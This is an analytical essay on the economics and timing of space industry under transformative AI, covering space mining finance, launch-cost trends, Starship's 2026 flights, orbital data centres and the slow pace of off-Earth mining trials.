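If investors require a return of 5% a year, a payoff after 15 years must be about 2 times the outlay. At 30%, it must be about 51 times. If the project has a one in three chance of success, the multiples rise to about 6 and 154. Space mining already has trouble raising money at today's returns. S&P Global reported that capital markets were funding it far less than mining on Earth. Rick Rule, a veteran mining investor, told S&P Global that he saw more promise over the next 20 years in technology for detecting what lies beneath Earth's surface.

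Transformative AI could make this problem worse. If a robot factory on Earth can pay for itself in a year or two, few investors will want to wait 15 years for a return on asteroid mining. The economist Matthew Weinzierl (2023) suggests that space could help rich countries escape "secular stagnation", a long period of weak growth with too few attractive investments. An industrial explosion would reverse this argument, because it would create many attractive investments that compete with space.

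AI would also shorten the wait, but a 15-year project would have to pay off in under three years to need the same multiple at 30% as it did at 5%. AI cuts the hypothetical ten-year project discussed earlier only to four years, because it can't speed up construction and trials. The original project had to return 1.6 times its outlay at 5%, while the faster one has to return 2.9 times at 30%, so it has become harder to finance despite the shorter wait. Cheaper robots could make up the difference by lowering the outlay. If the same payoff cost a tenth as much to produce, the project would be much more attractive than before.

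The argument also assumes that the payoff stays the same size while the economy grows. In standard growth models, the required return is

*r* = *ρ* + *θg*,

where *g* is the growth of consumption per person, *ρ* is how impatient people are, and *θ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1.5, growth of 2% gives a required return of 4%, and growth of 30% gives 46%. A fixed payoff after 15 years would then have to be about 290 times the outlay. But if the payoff grew in step with the economy, it would only have to be 5.7 times the outlay at the economy's starting size, compared with 1.3 times under slow growth. A company selling power or computing to a booming economy might be in this position. A company with one contract to supply water to a Moon base would not.

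Governments can accept lower returns than investors. *Space exploration and economic growth* (Corrado, Cropper and Rao, 2023) cites an estimate from Weinzierl that returning US public spending on space to its highest past levels would add $1.5–3 trillion to demand over two decades, or $75–150 billion a year. The paper also reports that American space activity in the 1960s and 1970s raised GDP by 2.2% on average after 20 years, through technologies that spread to other industries, while activity since the 1980s raised it by about 0.9%. Either effect is worth having in a slow-growing economy, but an economy growing at 30% a year would add 2.2% in a month, so governments would probably need a different reason to pay for space industry, such as military advantage.

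Equipment sent to another world also has to make enough product to justify its transport. Metzger (2023) models an industry that ships machines from one planet to another and exports what they make there, and applies the model to rocket propellant made on the Moon. The model includes the cost of transporting machinery relative to product, and the amount of product each tonne of machinery makes. If delivering a tonne of machinery to the Moon costs five times as much as delivering a tonne of propellant from Earth to the customer, each tonne of machinery has to make more than five tonnes of propellant just to cover its transport. Cheaper rockets would lower both delivery costs, so they wouldn't necessarily change the ratio between them. More durable machines would help by making more product over their lifetimes. Getting the product sooner would also help when required returns are high.

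### A model in which space mining overtakes mining on Earth

Few economists have included space mining in a growth model. Fleming, Lange and colleagues (2023) did so in *Mining in space could spur sustainable growth*, extending a standard neoclassical model in which society divides its output between consumption and several kinds of investment. They note that private companies had cut the cost of rocket launches by a factor of 20 in a decade, and examine what would follow if costs kept falling until mining the Moon or asteroids became feasible. The model does not predict that costs will fall that far, and it does not assume transformative AI.

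Corrado and colleagues describe the best path for investment in the model:

1. Investment in mines on Earth rises at first, because those mines are more productive and benefit from a long history of research.
2. Society spends money on research, which makes mining equipment in space more productive.
3. Investment then shifts sharply from Earth to space, and the output of metal from space eventually overtakes Earth's.

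A limit on greenhouse gas emissions from Earth drives the shift to mining in space, and a tighter limit brings the shift sooner. Universe Today's *Environmental Concerns Could Drive Asteroid Mining* quotes the paper's statement that the transition "could require an upper limit on the environmental and social costs on Earth". Without such a limit, mines on Earth could keep their cost advantage for much longer.

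According to a press report by Yirka (2023), *Two groups look at the economic viability of mining asteroids*, the calculations suggest that asteroids could become the main source of precious metals over the next 30 to 40 years. Mugglehead's *Asteroids could be the primary source of precious metals* gives the same range. Neither the paper's abstract nor the account by Corrado and colleagues gives any number of years, and the abstract stresses "the high uncertainty around the topic". The 30-to-40-year range is best treated as a press description of one possible path rather than as a forecast by Fleming and colleagues.

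A simpler calculation shows how AI might change the timing. Suppose an emissions limit stops mines on Earth from growing, and mines in space are ready to supply all further growth. Output from space then equals Earth's when total metal use has doubled. That takes 35 years if metal use grows by 2% a year, but one year if it doubles annually. AI could also delay the start of this shift, because mines that run on clean electricity could produce far more metal under the same limit. If emissions per tonne fell by 90%, Earth's output could grow tenfold before reaching the limit, which would take more than a century at 2% growth but less than four years with annual doubling.

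Another difficulty is that a large new supply of metal from asteroids would lower prices. Newspapers often ignore this and value an asteroid by multiplying its metal content by today's prices. Dahl, Gilbert and Lange (2019), in *Prospects for Mining Asteroids*, modelled new companies entering the metal markets to estimate what asteroid miners might be paid. As an illustration, suppose that a 1% fall in the price of a metal raises demand by only 0.5%. An asteroid miner that doubled the world's supply would cut the price to a quarter, and would earn only a quarter of what the whole market was worth before. The new supply could also severely damage existing producers. According to Harvard International Review's *Economics of the Stars*, cobalt from asteroids could wreck the cobalt industry of the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

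Even if space mining took over some metal markets completely, it would not amount to large-scale space industry. The world's newly mined platinum sells for perhaps $10–20 billion a year, less than 2% of the $1.15 trillion needed to reach 1% of world output. To reach that level, space mining would have to supply bulk metals or support much larger industries in space. Ian Lange, who worked on both models, now doubts that anyone can make a working economy out of mining metals from asteroids, according to Colorado School of Mines, where he teaches.

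### How long there would be room on Earth

Even a company with unlimited robots would normally build on Earth while Earth had cheaper sites. Suppose solar electricity costs $30 per megawatt-hour on the ground, not counting land, and $300 in space. With the panels in Binder's design, a square metre of sunny land produces about 0.35 megawatt-hours a year. Companies would prefer to build on the ground until rents reached almost $950,000 per hectare a year, more than two thousand times the typical rent for American cropland. These prices are illustrative, but a large cost advantage on Earth would take a long time to disappear unless land became extremely scarce.

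There is room for a lot of growth before that happens. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares present energy use of about 18 terawatts with the 6,000 terawatts that solar panels could supply if they covered all land, a 333-fold increase or a little over eight doublings. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out earlier, at around 100 terawatts, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs may not need caesium. The series describes copper as a problem only once panels cover most of the land, but by its own figures the system would need all known copper resources at about 1,700 terawatts, when panels covered less than a third of it. Aluminium could replace copper in some of the wiring.

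Fusion would not avoid these limits for long. DSHR's Blog (2026) discusses what Nachtrieb and Smith call the Kelvin limit. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth has to radiate into space. Fusion and fossil fuels add new heat, whereas solar panels mostly use energy that would have warmed the ground anyway. Using about a hundred times as much energy as today, all from fusion, would warm the planet roughly as strongly as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

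The usual reply to the Earth-first argument is that eight doublings might not take long. With his solar design, Binder tries to find out how fast energy production could grow if it were optimised for speed. He starts from the energy payback time, the time a system needs to produce as much energy as it took to build. An economy that runs on solar panels can't grow faster than the panels can replace the energy used to make them. Today's silicon panels take about a year to do this, largely because manufacturers make them heavy enough to last for decades.

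Binder's panels are thin plastic films that weigh about 100 grams per square metre and only have to last one year. Robots unroll them on the ground and staple them down. Iron-air batteries store power for the night, and aluminium lines carry it up to 1,000 kilometres. The whole system generates as much energy as was used to make it in about 10 days. If that were the only limit, the system could double every 7 days. Counting the energy needed to build the factories raises the doubling time to 13 days, and counting delays in construction and supply raises it to 16. Across four versions of the design, the shortest possible doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even if every step in the supply chain adds 12 days of transport.

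The table shows how long it would take to reach three levels of solar power on Earth at different doubling times, assuming that energy use grows as fast as the economy.

| Doubling time | Panels on 1% of land (60 TW) | All known copper resources in use (1,700 TW) | Panels on all land (6,000 TW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years (economists' median growth with rapid AI progress) | 35 years | 132 years | 169 years |
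| 17 months (Binder's limit with ordinary solar panels) | 2.5 years | 9 years | 12 years |
| 1 year (Davidson and Hadshar's first robot factories) | 1.7 years | 6.6 years | 8.4 years |
| 16 days (Binder's fast solar design) | 4 weeks | 15 weeks | 19 weeks |

The bottom row is an upper limit for energy alone, and a real economy would probably grow more slowly. Binder allows for decades of engineering progress, and some of the parts are unproven. Nobody has produced the solar cells at scale, and researchers have tested one battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, but it would need to last a year. He also thinks robots and chips, which need long supply chains and advanced factories, could limit growth more than energy. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* had also expected advanced chip production to be the main bottleneck, but on reflection thought this unlikely to prevent fairly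 fast growth. Even if Binder is wrong by a factor of 20, the doubling time would still be less than a year, and industry would fill the available land within a decade.

People are also unlikely to let industry cover all the land. They live on some of it, farm much of the rest, and would want to protect forests and parks. If they allowed solar panels on only 1% of the land, an area about the size of Mongolia, energy use on the ground could grow little more than threefold. Limits on land use and pollution on Earth would push industry into space sooner, as the emissions limit does in the model by Fleming and colleagues. Sceptics usually cite regulation as a reason for a long lag, though, and rules about launches or property in space might well have that effect.

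The flow of capital could reverse in the same way. While industry on Earth is doubling quickly, high returns there draw money away from space. Once the best sites are full, returns on Earth fall and owners of robots have to look elsewhere. Space industry might therefore stay tiny through most of an industrial explosion and then grow very suddenly. Investors who foresaw this would start only somewhat early, because they would forgo high returns on Earth for every year they waited for their space investments to pay off.

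Whether the equipment would be ready in time is much less certain. If industry doubled every year, it would cover 1% of the land in under two years and all of it in a little over eight. A mining system that needed ten years of trials in space would not be ready before the land ran out unless its trials had begun before transformative AI. If they had not, growth on Earth would slow for lack of room, and the lag between advanced AI and large-scale space industry would depend mainly on how long the trials took.

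## Launch records and the case of orbital data centres

The first mining equipment, factories and computers in space will have to come from Earth, so the price and capacity of rockets limit how fast any space industry can start. Launch also has better records than any other part of the subject.

### The experience curve for launch

Terzi and Nicoli collected data on 4,405 launches between 1960 and 2025, covering more than 330 rocket configurations. In 2024 dollars, the average cost of sending a kilogram to low orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025. Most of the early fall came during the race to the Moon, which brought the average down to roughly $20,000. It rose slightly after the last Saturn V flew and then hardly moved until the early 1990s.

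Terzi and Nicoli fit an experience curve to these figures. In simplified form it is

ln *c* = *a* + *b* ln *M*,

where *c* is the average cost per kilogram in a given year and *M* is all the payload capacity launched up to then. The slope *b* is about −0.34. Doubling *M* multiplies the cost by 2^*b*, or about 0.79, so each doubling of cumulative payload cuts the cost by 21.2%. The equation does not show which caused which. Experience makes rockets cheaper, but cheaper rockets also attract more payload.

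By this measure launch has improved slightly faster than solar panels, whose price fell by 20.2% with each doubling of installed capacity between 1975 and 2019. It has also improved faster than transatlantic shipping of wheat and cotton, whose cost fell by 15.5% with each doubling of freight after steamships arrived in 1819. But solar panels became far cheaper overall, by 99.8% between 1975 and 2023 compared with 85.3% for launch, because their makers increased cumulative output much more. Launch benefits little from its faster rate of improvement because customers rarely order enough to double cumulative output.

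The central projection is $1,600 per kilogram by 2030 and $300 by 2040, if payload keeps growing at 13.3% a year, its average since 2010. This projection doesn't use the 21.2% figure. Costs began falling faster around 2010, when SpaceX introduced the Falcon 9, and Terzi and Nicoli use the steeper slope since then. The choice makes a large difference. If cumulative payload grows by 13.3% a year, it doubles 2.7 times in 15 years, with these results:

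| Period used for the slope | Fall in cost per doubling | Cost per kilogram in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–2025 | 21.2% | about $2,000 |
| Since the Cold War | about 44% | about $800 |
| Since 2010 | about 60% (implied by the projection) | $300 |

Most of the steep decline in launch costs over the past three decades came from payload moving to cheaper rockets, with little due to practice with any one rocket. Within a single family of rockets, costs fell by only about 6% per doubling, or 8% since the Cold War. A price of $300 therefore probably requires at least one more rocket that undercuts the Falcon 9 as thoroughly as the Falcon 9 undercut its predecessors.

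Terzi and Nicoli also ran a hindcast, fitting the curve to data up to 2015 and using it to predict the next ten years. The results suggest that their method underestimates how far costs will fall. The best version stayed within its margin of error only until 2023. But this is one test, on a decade in which SpaceX took over most of the market. The same test starting in 1975 would probably have overestimated the fall, since costs then stayed roughly flat for more than 15 years.

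The price customers pay can also be higher than the cost in the data, which includes making each rocket but not developing it, and assumes that the rocket flies full. SpaceX carries roughly 75% of the world's payload, and a company with so little competition can keep much of the saving from lower costs instead of lowering its prices.

### How long until a million tonnes a year

Terzi and Nicoli's central scenario implies that the world's rockets could carry 9,100 tonnes to low orbit in 2030. Heavy industry in space would need far more. A million tonnes a year is an arbitrary threshold, but Elon Musk has proposed launching that much for data centres. It is 110 times the 2030 figure, so if capacity grows at an annual rate *g*, it would reach that level ln(110)/ln(1 + *g*) years after 2030.

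| Annual growth after 2030 | Period with that average growth | Year of the first million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2000–2019 | about 2150 |
| 7.5% | 1995–2025 | about 2095 |
| 13.3% | 2010–2025 | about 2068 |
| 21% | 2016–2025 | about 2055 |
| 31% | Since 2020 | about 2047 |

None of these rates includes the effects of advanced AI. Applying the two fastest from 2025 instead of 2030 would make their dates two or three years earlier. But rockets carry less than their full capacity. SpaceX has launched about 7,400 tonnes since 2023, more than 80% of the world total, according to its share prospectus, as reported by Fortune (2026). The world total is therefore at most about 3,100 tonnes a year, whereas Terzi and Nicoli's scenario implies a capacity of about 4,900 tonnes in 2025. Counting actual mass instead of capacity would make most of the dates two to six years later.

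The range of a century comes entirely from the choice of period, and the recent acceleration comes mostly from SpaceX launching its own Starlink internet satellites. Starlink cannot drive growth of 31% a year until 2047, so some other customer would have to. If AI-run factories doubled the tonnage every year, the rate Davidson and Hadshar estimate for robot factories, it would reach a million tonnes less than seven years after 2030. The extrapolation therefore supports a lag of decades only if advanced AI barely changes the trends in rocket production and launch demand.

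Launching a million tonnes a year would take roughly 8,800 Starship flights, or 24 a day, at the payload of about 114 tonnes that Terzi and Nicoli assume.

### Heavy rockets in December 2026

Starship, SpaceX's fully reusable rocket, flew four times between January and mid-November 2026. When its third version first flew, on 22 May, one of the booster's 33 engines shut down early and others failed to run properly during the attempted return, according to Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises "epic" Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026). Another test followed in late July.

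Starship first reached orbit on 28 September and released 26 Starlink satellites, but SpaceX cut the mission short after an engine failure. Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026) describes the flight on 13 November, when SpaceX planned to catch both stages with the arms of its launch tower. The booster failed to return to the tower and splashed down in the Gulf of Mexico. The upper stage released another 26 satellites, and the tower caught it the next day, after 22.5 hours in flight. Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) reports that this was the first tower catch of an upper stage.

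Starship began delivering payloads in the second half of 2026, as promised in the prospectus. Individual flights slipped by days. For example, SpaceX moved the September launch from the 22nd to the 28th without giving a reason (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX pushes next Starship launch back to Sept. 28*). Longer delays have been common in SpaceX's history, including its missed Mars date. The next large step for lunar industry, an in-orbit demonstration of the Starship Moon lander, is scheduled for no earlier than June 2027 (NextLiftoff, *Starship launch schedule*).

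The rate of flights is a bigger concern than any single date. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google estimate that launch prices could fall below $200 per kilogram by about 2035, but only with about 180 Starship launches a year. They base this on SpaceX's prices, which have fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. At 180 flights a year, that mass would double often enough to bring the price below $200 by then. With 70% fewer flights, the price could still fall to $300.

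*Data centers in space* (Giella, 2026) reports that SpaceX made 165 orbital flights in 2025, up from 25 in 2020. The 2025 total was 23% higher than in 2024, slower growth than the Falcons' earlier doubling every 17 months. If Starship matched that doubling rate, starting from four flights in 2026, it would reach 180 a year in about 2034. This estimate is generous, since the Falcon 9 took 15 years from its first flight to approach 180 flights a year.

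No other heavy rocket could take over if Starship failed. Blue Origin's New Glenn was out of service in June 2026, when the company promised to resume flights by the end of the year. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX targets May 19 for debut of Starship Version 3* (2026) reports that NASA's head wanted another rocket for Blue Origin's Moon landers, to keep the lunar programme on schedule. China is developing reusable rockets. Terzi and Nicoli warn that governments may prefer expensive domestic rockets to dependence on one American company. That would slow the fall in average cost, because much of that fall has come from customers switching to cheaper rockets.

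### Plans for computers in orbit

O'Neill's power satellites and the asteroid companies lacked buyers, but orbital data centres might have them. These are solar-powered computers in orbit that would do the work of data centres on the ground. Customers on Earth already spend heavily on computing, and an orbital data centre can send them the results by radio or laser. Orbital data centres are therefore the nearest test of whether anything could create large demand for industry in space.

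| Organisation | Plan | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Starcloud, a start-up | Satellite with one advanced Nvidia chip | Launched November 2025 |
| Google | Test satellite for its Suncatcher project | Launched 1 October 2026 |
| SpaceX | First AI computing satellite | 2027 |
| SpaceX | Large-scale deployment | 2028 |
| China | A "space cloud" | 2030 |
| Blue Origin | More than 50,000 satellites | No date given |

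The hardware so far is small. *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space* (O'Callaghan, 2026) says Starcloud's satellite was the size of a small fridge, and *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (Ruwitch and Brumfiel, 2026) describes Google's similarly. Google plans a year of experiments. About a dozen demonstration satellites for AI are in orbit, whereas SpaceX plans a million.

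Musk said in January 2026 that AI in space was a "no-brainer" and could become the cheapest option within two or three years. SpaceX was more careful in its filing to investors, warning that orbital computing and industry on the Moon "may not achieve commercial viability", as The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reports. The law requires companies to list such risks, and doing so protects them from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what SpaceX's managers expect. SpaceX also wrote that the timeline for launching 100 gigawatts of computing a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine", which is more informative because it concerns dates.

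People outside the space companies mostly give later dates. Karen Howard of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) told Newsweek that she expects orbital centres big enough to replace large ones on the ground to arrive in the mid-2030s. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, thinks it "highly unlikely" that orbital centres will make economic sense in the next decade or two, mainly because launches are infrequent and expensive. A report from the Innovation for Cool Earth Forum, a climate conference, puts the technology years rather than decades away, but calculates that meeting 10% of the AI demand projected for 2030 would take at least 700 launches a year of Starship-sized rockets. Starship would reach that rate in about 2037 if its launches increased at the Falcons' best pace.

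### Heat, radiation and repair

A computer in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. An ideal surface at temperature *T*, in kelvin, radiates *σT*⁴ watts per square metre, where *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 370 K (97°C) that is about 1,060 watts per square metre, so a satellite producing 100 kilowatts of heat would need about 94 square metres of radiator surface, counting both sides.

Real radiators need to be larger. The physicist Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, assumes a temperature of 350 K and allows for imperfect surfaces, heat arriving from outside, and 25% extra power to run the satellite. He gets 250 square metres for each 100 kilowatts of computing. The consultancy BCG puts the figure at about 400, but says new designs could cut this substantially and SpaceX's latest radiators suggest faster progress than expected. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) calls cooling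 on this scale unproven. Physics does not rule it out, but every square metre adds weight. Turyshev's radiators weigh 12.5 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, compared with 16.9 for the solar panels. Chips that run hotter would help, since a radiator at 370 K gives off 25% more heat than one at 350 K.

Radiation looks less serious than people once feared. Google tested one of its AI chips in a proton beam to imitate the radiation in orbit. Five years there, behind shielding equivalent to about 10 millimetres of aluminium, would give the chip a dose of 750 rad. Its memory began to show irregularities only at 2,000 rad, and the accumulated dose caused no permanent failures at up to 15,000. BCG's warning that electronics can fail within 30 to 50 days applies to unprotected ones. The beam also caused silent errors, at a rate equal to about nine a year per chip in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues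 think this rate is probably acceptable for answering users' requests, where it would spoil about one answer in three million, but have not settled whether it is acceptable for training a model.

Repair is further off. On the ground a technician can swap a failed part, but in orbit one failure may end the whole satellite's working life. Turyshev estimates the effect as

*λT* / (1 − e^(−*λT*)),

where *λ* is the share of satellites lost per year and *T* their planned life. If 10% fail each year over five years, computing costs 27% more than it would if none failed. At 20% a year it costs 58% more. BCG rates repair in orbit at 4 or 5 on NASA's nine-point scale of technical readiness and expects it to take more than ten years to mature, partly because nobody will invest much in repair robots until there are many satellites to repair. Transformative AI with good robots would probably shorten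 that wait more than it would shorten the wait for cheap launch.

Training large models in orbit is also difficult because thousands of machines have to exchange results continually, and laser links between satellites carry far less data than the cables in a building. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, compares a one-gigawatt centre on the ground with 8,000 satellites in formation. He finds that 28,800 terabytes a second can pass between one half of the machines and the other on the ground, compared with between 2 and 10 in orbit. As a rough indication, training would cost more than 100 times as much in orbit, and he considers even ten years optimistic for making it competitive. Google is working on links a hundred times faster, which would close much of the gap. Running a finished model is easier, because each satellite could handle requests on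 its own.

### What the cost studies find

Musk's estimate that space will soon be the cheapest place for computing assumes very light satellites. He has spoken of 100 kilowatts per tonne, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Independent studies assume more mass per kilowatt.

| Estimate | Kilograms per kilowatt | Launch cost of 1 GW at $1,500/kg | Launch cost of 1 GW at $300/kg | Computing from a million tonnes |
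|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 10 | $15 billion | $3 billion | 100 GW |
| BCG (implied) | 20 | $30 billion | $6 billion | 50 GW |
| Turyshev | 34–59 | $51–89 billion | $10–18 billion | 17–29 GW |

According to van Berkel, a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground costs $35–60 billion to build and uses about $0.6 billion of electricity a year. Satellites in low orbit last about five years, so free sunlight would save roughly $3 billion over their lives. At $300 per kilogram, launching them would cost about that much on Musk's figures and three to six times as much on Turyshev's. Google's researchers use a wider range of prices for power on the ground, with a top end five times van Berkel's figure. On that basis, they find that launch at $200 per kilogram could cost about as much as the electricity it replaces, but they leave out the cost of building the satellites.

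Orbital data centres could also save the money that companies spend on land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. Turyshev puts these costs at $10,000–40,000 per kilowatt, excluding the chips, which both kinds of centre need. A satellite system weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt could match this only if launch and construction together cost no more than $250–1,000 per kilogram. The Falcon 9's public launch price alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times as high. Even the $300 launch price that Terzi and Nicoli project for 2040 would exceed the $250 limit, and would leave $700 per kilogram to build the satellite under the $1,000 limit.

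BCG compares total costs over 20 years and finds that a data centre in orbit now costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as one on the ground, at $660–750 million per megawatt against $230–300 million. Launch makes up about a fifth of the orbital total, so orbit would still cost about twice as much if launches were free. In five to ten years, with launch costs down by 67%, satellites half as heavy and a 10% failure rate, the cost ratio falls to about 1.5. In BCG's most favourable case it reaches 1.1. All these figures assume that companies have already solved the technical and manufacturing problems.

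The independent studies therefore do not support Musk's date, although they leave open near parity later. According to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*, Google's head of data centre energy said in November 2026 that computing in space could cost up to 100 times as much as on the ground. That is hard to reconcile with BCG's figures unless it describes small early systems. Several of these people also have a commercial interest in the question. Musk was preparing to offer shares in SpaceX, and Garman's company rents out computers on the ground.

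The best technical reply to the cost studies is that they start from satellites much like present ones. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes building solar cells, chips and a radiator into a single panel, as part of a 16-megawatt satellite with almost every component designed for the purpose. The radiator would also support the solar cells, which saves structural weight. The paper argues that a market worth trillions of dollars a year would pay for this kind of redesign. Advanced AI might also be good at redesigning thousands of parts, so cost studies from 2026 could soon be out of date.

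### Why companies might pay more for orbit

Companies may pay more to put data centres in orbit if they can't get permission to build them on the ground. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count, and sided against the centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

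These votes strengthen the case for orbital data centres. Tokos (2026) notes in *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* that executives already present them as a way around overloaded power grids and local opposition. If opposition delays a centre on the ground for several years, a satellite that costs 1.5 times as much but starts work sooner could be the better investment.

But orbital data centres can't relieve a shortage of sites in the 2020s. American data centres may need an extra 17 to 46 gigawatts between 2023 and 2028, which Turyshev equates to 170,000 to 461,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each. Starship carried 26 satellites on each of its two orbital flights. If computing satellites were the same size, a single gigawatt would take about 385 launches. By the mid-2030s, companies may have found towns, or other countries, that want the tax revenue from data centres.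 Orbital data centres could also face opposition. The Cool Earth report recommends delaying large deployments until regulators have assessed the risks.

Governments have their own reasons to pay extra for computing in orbit. The University of Virginia's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* cites the value to national security of computers physically separate from those on the ground, and China's plan to build orbital computing into its military and intelligence strategy. BCG adds other possible uses, such as handling government data that must not cross a border and processing satellite data before sending it down. Turyshev agrees that processing satellite data in orbit makes sense early on. These markets are real but much smaller than the market for general computing.

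BCG expects orbit to take 10–15% of the world market for AI data centres by 2040, worth $240–320 billion a year. This is one of the few published forecasts that comes near large-scale space industry. That revenue equals 0.2–0.3% of today's world output, and would have to be about four or five times higher to reach the 1% mark. BCG does not base the forecast on transformative AI, which could raise demand for computing enormously and let robots build satellites in huge numbers. Such AI would also make data centres on the ground cheaper to build, but that would not win over the voters who keep them out. Orbital computing could therefore pass 1% of world output within a few years of transformative AI, even if mines on the Moon took decades.

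Such an industry would still depend on Earth for everything except sunlight. Factories on the ground would make the satellites, which would burn up in the atmosphere after about five years. Van Berkel cites a simulation in which 10,000 tonnes of burning material changed temperatures in the upper atmosphere by 1.5°C. A million tonnes burning up each year would be a hundred times that amount. Building satellites from lunar material could reduce the number of launches from Earth, but the operators would first need working mines and factories on the Moon.

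## Physical testing and building up industry from local materials

A lunar factory that made its own equipment would need a steady supply of soil, and nobody has yet dug soil beyond Earth on an industrial scale. *Mining beyond Earth with Space Robots* (Li, Nie et al., 2026) divides space mining into six steps: mapping from a distance, close inspection, taking small samples, large-scale digging, refining, and using the product. Spacecraft have done the first three many times, but experience with the other three comes almost entirely from tests on Earth.

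### What machines have made and collected off Earth

The best-known exception is MOXIE, an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover that made oxygen from the carbon dioxide in Martian air. It ran 16 times between 2021 and 2023 and produced 122 grams in total, at up to 12 grams an hour. NASA estimates that a rocket carrying four astronauts off Mars would need about 25 tonnes of oxygen, which MOXIE would take almost 240 years to make at its best rate.

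Asteroid missions have also returned very little. Japan's Hayabusa brought back less than a milligram in 2010 and Hayabusa2 brought back 5.4 grams in 2020, while NASA's OSIRIS-REx returned 121.6 grams in 2023. On 5 December 2026 China's Tianwen-2 collected material with brushes and gas jets from 2016 HO3, the smallest body any spacecraft has sampled, according to People's Daily Online's *China's Tianwen-2 probe conducts first asteroid sampling* (2026). Its capsule should reach Earth by the end of 2027. Apollo astronauts brought 382 kilograms back from the Moon, and two Chinese robotic missions there returned a little under 2 kilograms each.

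Companies have made small quantities of valuable goods in orbit, but from materials sent from Earth. In early 2024 a machine on the International Space Station drew nearly 12 kilometres of optical fibre, which would weigh roughly 600 grams at a standard thickness. In the same year Varda Space Industries landed a capsule containing crystals of an HIV drug, and a European printer on the station made its first metal parts.

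Santomartino, Rodriguez Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Microbial biomining from asteroidal material onboard the international space station*, tested whether microbes could extract metal from rock. Each sample was 0.79 grams of crushed meteorite, alone or with a fungus, a bacterium or both. In 19 days, the samples with the fungus alone released 11.9% of their palladium. The researchers estimate that a 1,000-cubic-metre tank would yield about $10 worth of palladium. At the experiment's ratio of rock to liquid, that tank would hold about 158 tonnes of rock.

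| Process | Largest amount so far | Amount industry needs or handles |
|---|---|---|
| Making oxygen from Martian air | 122 grams | 25 tonnes for one crewed launch from Mars |
| Returning rock and dust from an asteroid | 121.6 grams | Over 300 tonnes in one load of a large mining truck |
| Making optical fibre in orbit | About 12 km | Hundreds of millions of km a year on Earth |
| Dissolving palladium from rock in orbit | About a billionth of a gram | About 200 tonnes a year mined on Earth |

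The tiny amounts in these tests show how much experience is missing. They aren't evidence that larger machines would fail, because engineers designed most of the tests to find out whether a process worked. NASA's planned IPEx excavator would be a big step up, with a goal of moving up to 10 tonnes of lunar soil.

Landing on the Moon is still unreliable. Firefly's Blue Ghost landed upright in March 2025 and worked for two weeks. Four days after that landing, Intuitive Machines' Athena fell on its side and could not use its ice drill, and a lander from the Japanese company ispace crashed in June. Machines that land safely can last a long time. Li and colleagues list working lives from 12 days for India's Pragyan rover to more than 6.8 years for China's Yutu-2.

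### Why trials take time

Tianwen-2 left Earth in May 2025, reached its asteroid in July 2026 and should start back in April 2027. Travel takes up about 22 months of its 31-month round trip. An AI that did all the work at the asteroid instantly would shorten the trip by less than a third, even if the spacecraft could leave at any time. The orbits of Earth and the asteroid may not allow that. If engineers needed five trips, each using lessons from the last, they would finish in about nine years with such an AI and 13 years without it. Mars has a similar problem, since good launch dates come only once every 26 months.

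The Moon is only a few days away, which makes it a much better place to learn. But a short delay can still set a lunar mission back by months. Kovac (2026) reports in *China delays ambitious Chang'e 7 mission to find water on the moon* that China called off the 24 August 2026 launch of Chang'e 7, which will look for ice near the south pole, probably in part because of a typhoon, and will not try again until at least 2027. The lander relies mainly on solar power, so it has to arrive before a long period of sunlight. David (2026), in *What Delayed China's Moon Mission?*, cites a preliminary estimate that the site may have only around 100 days of particularly good light a year. A nuclear power source would remove this limit, so the constraint is partly financial.

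Testing for wear causes other delays. Suppose a company wants to be 95% sure that its drills run for an average of at least two years between failures. If failures happen at random, it needs about six machine-years of running without a failure, because drills that only just met the target would run that long without failing about 5% of the time (e⁻³). The company could complete six machine-years in a month by running 72 drills at once. But seals and bearings also wear out with age, and a seal that always wears out in its eighteenth month would pass the one-month test every time. Engineers often speed up such tests by running parts hotter or faster, but this works only if they already know what causes the wear.

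Ground tests also reproduce space conditions poorly. A vacuum chamber can reproduce the vacuum and the temperatures, which on the Moon range from −190 to 127°C, but it can't reduce gravity. Drop towers and diving aircraft reduce it only briefly. Engineers can hang a rover from cables to support some of its weight, but the cables pull on only a few points of its body, and the soil grains under its wheels keep their full Earth weight. Li and colleagues say that test sites rarely combine low gravity, vacuum, radiation, heat cycles and realistic soil. Lunar and asteroid soil can also clump and carry an electric charge, which wears down tools and clogs conveyors.

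Digging depends heavily on gravity because a machine's weight holds it against the ground. A one-tonne excavator weighs about a sixth as much on the Moon as on Earth. On a small asteroid it might weigh no more than an apple does on Earth, so a shovel would push the machine away from the surface. NASA's RASSOR excavators reduce the problem by digging with drums that turn in opposite directions, so that most of the sideways forces cancel.

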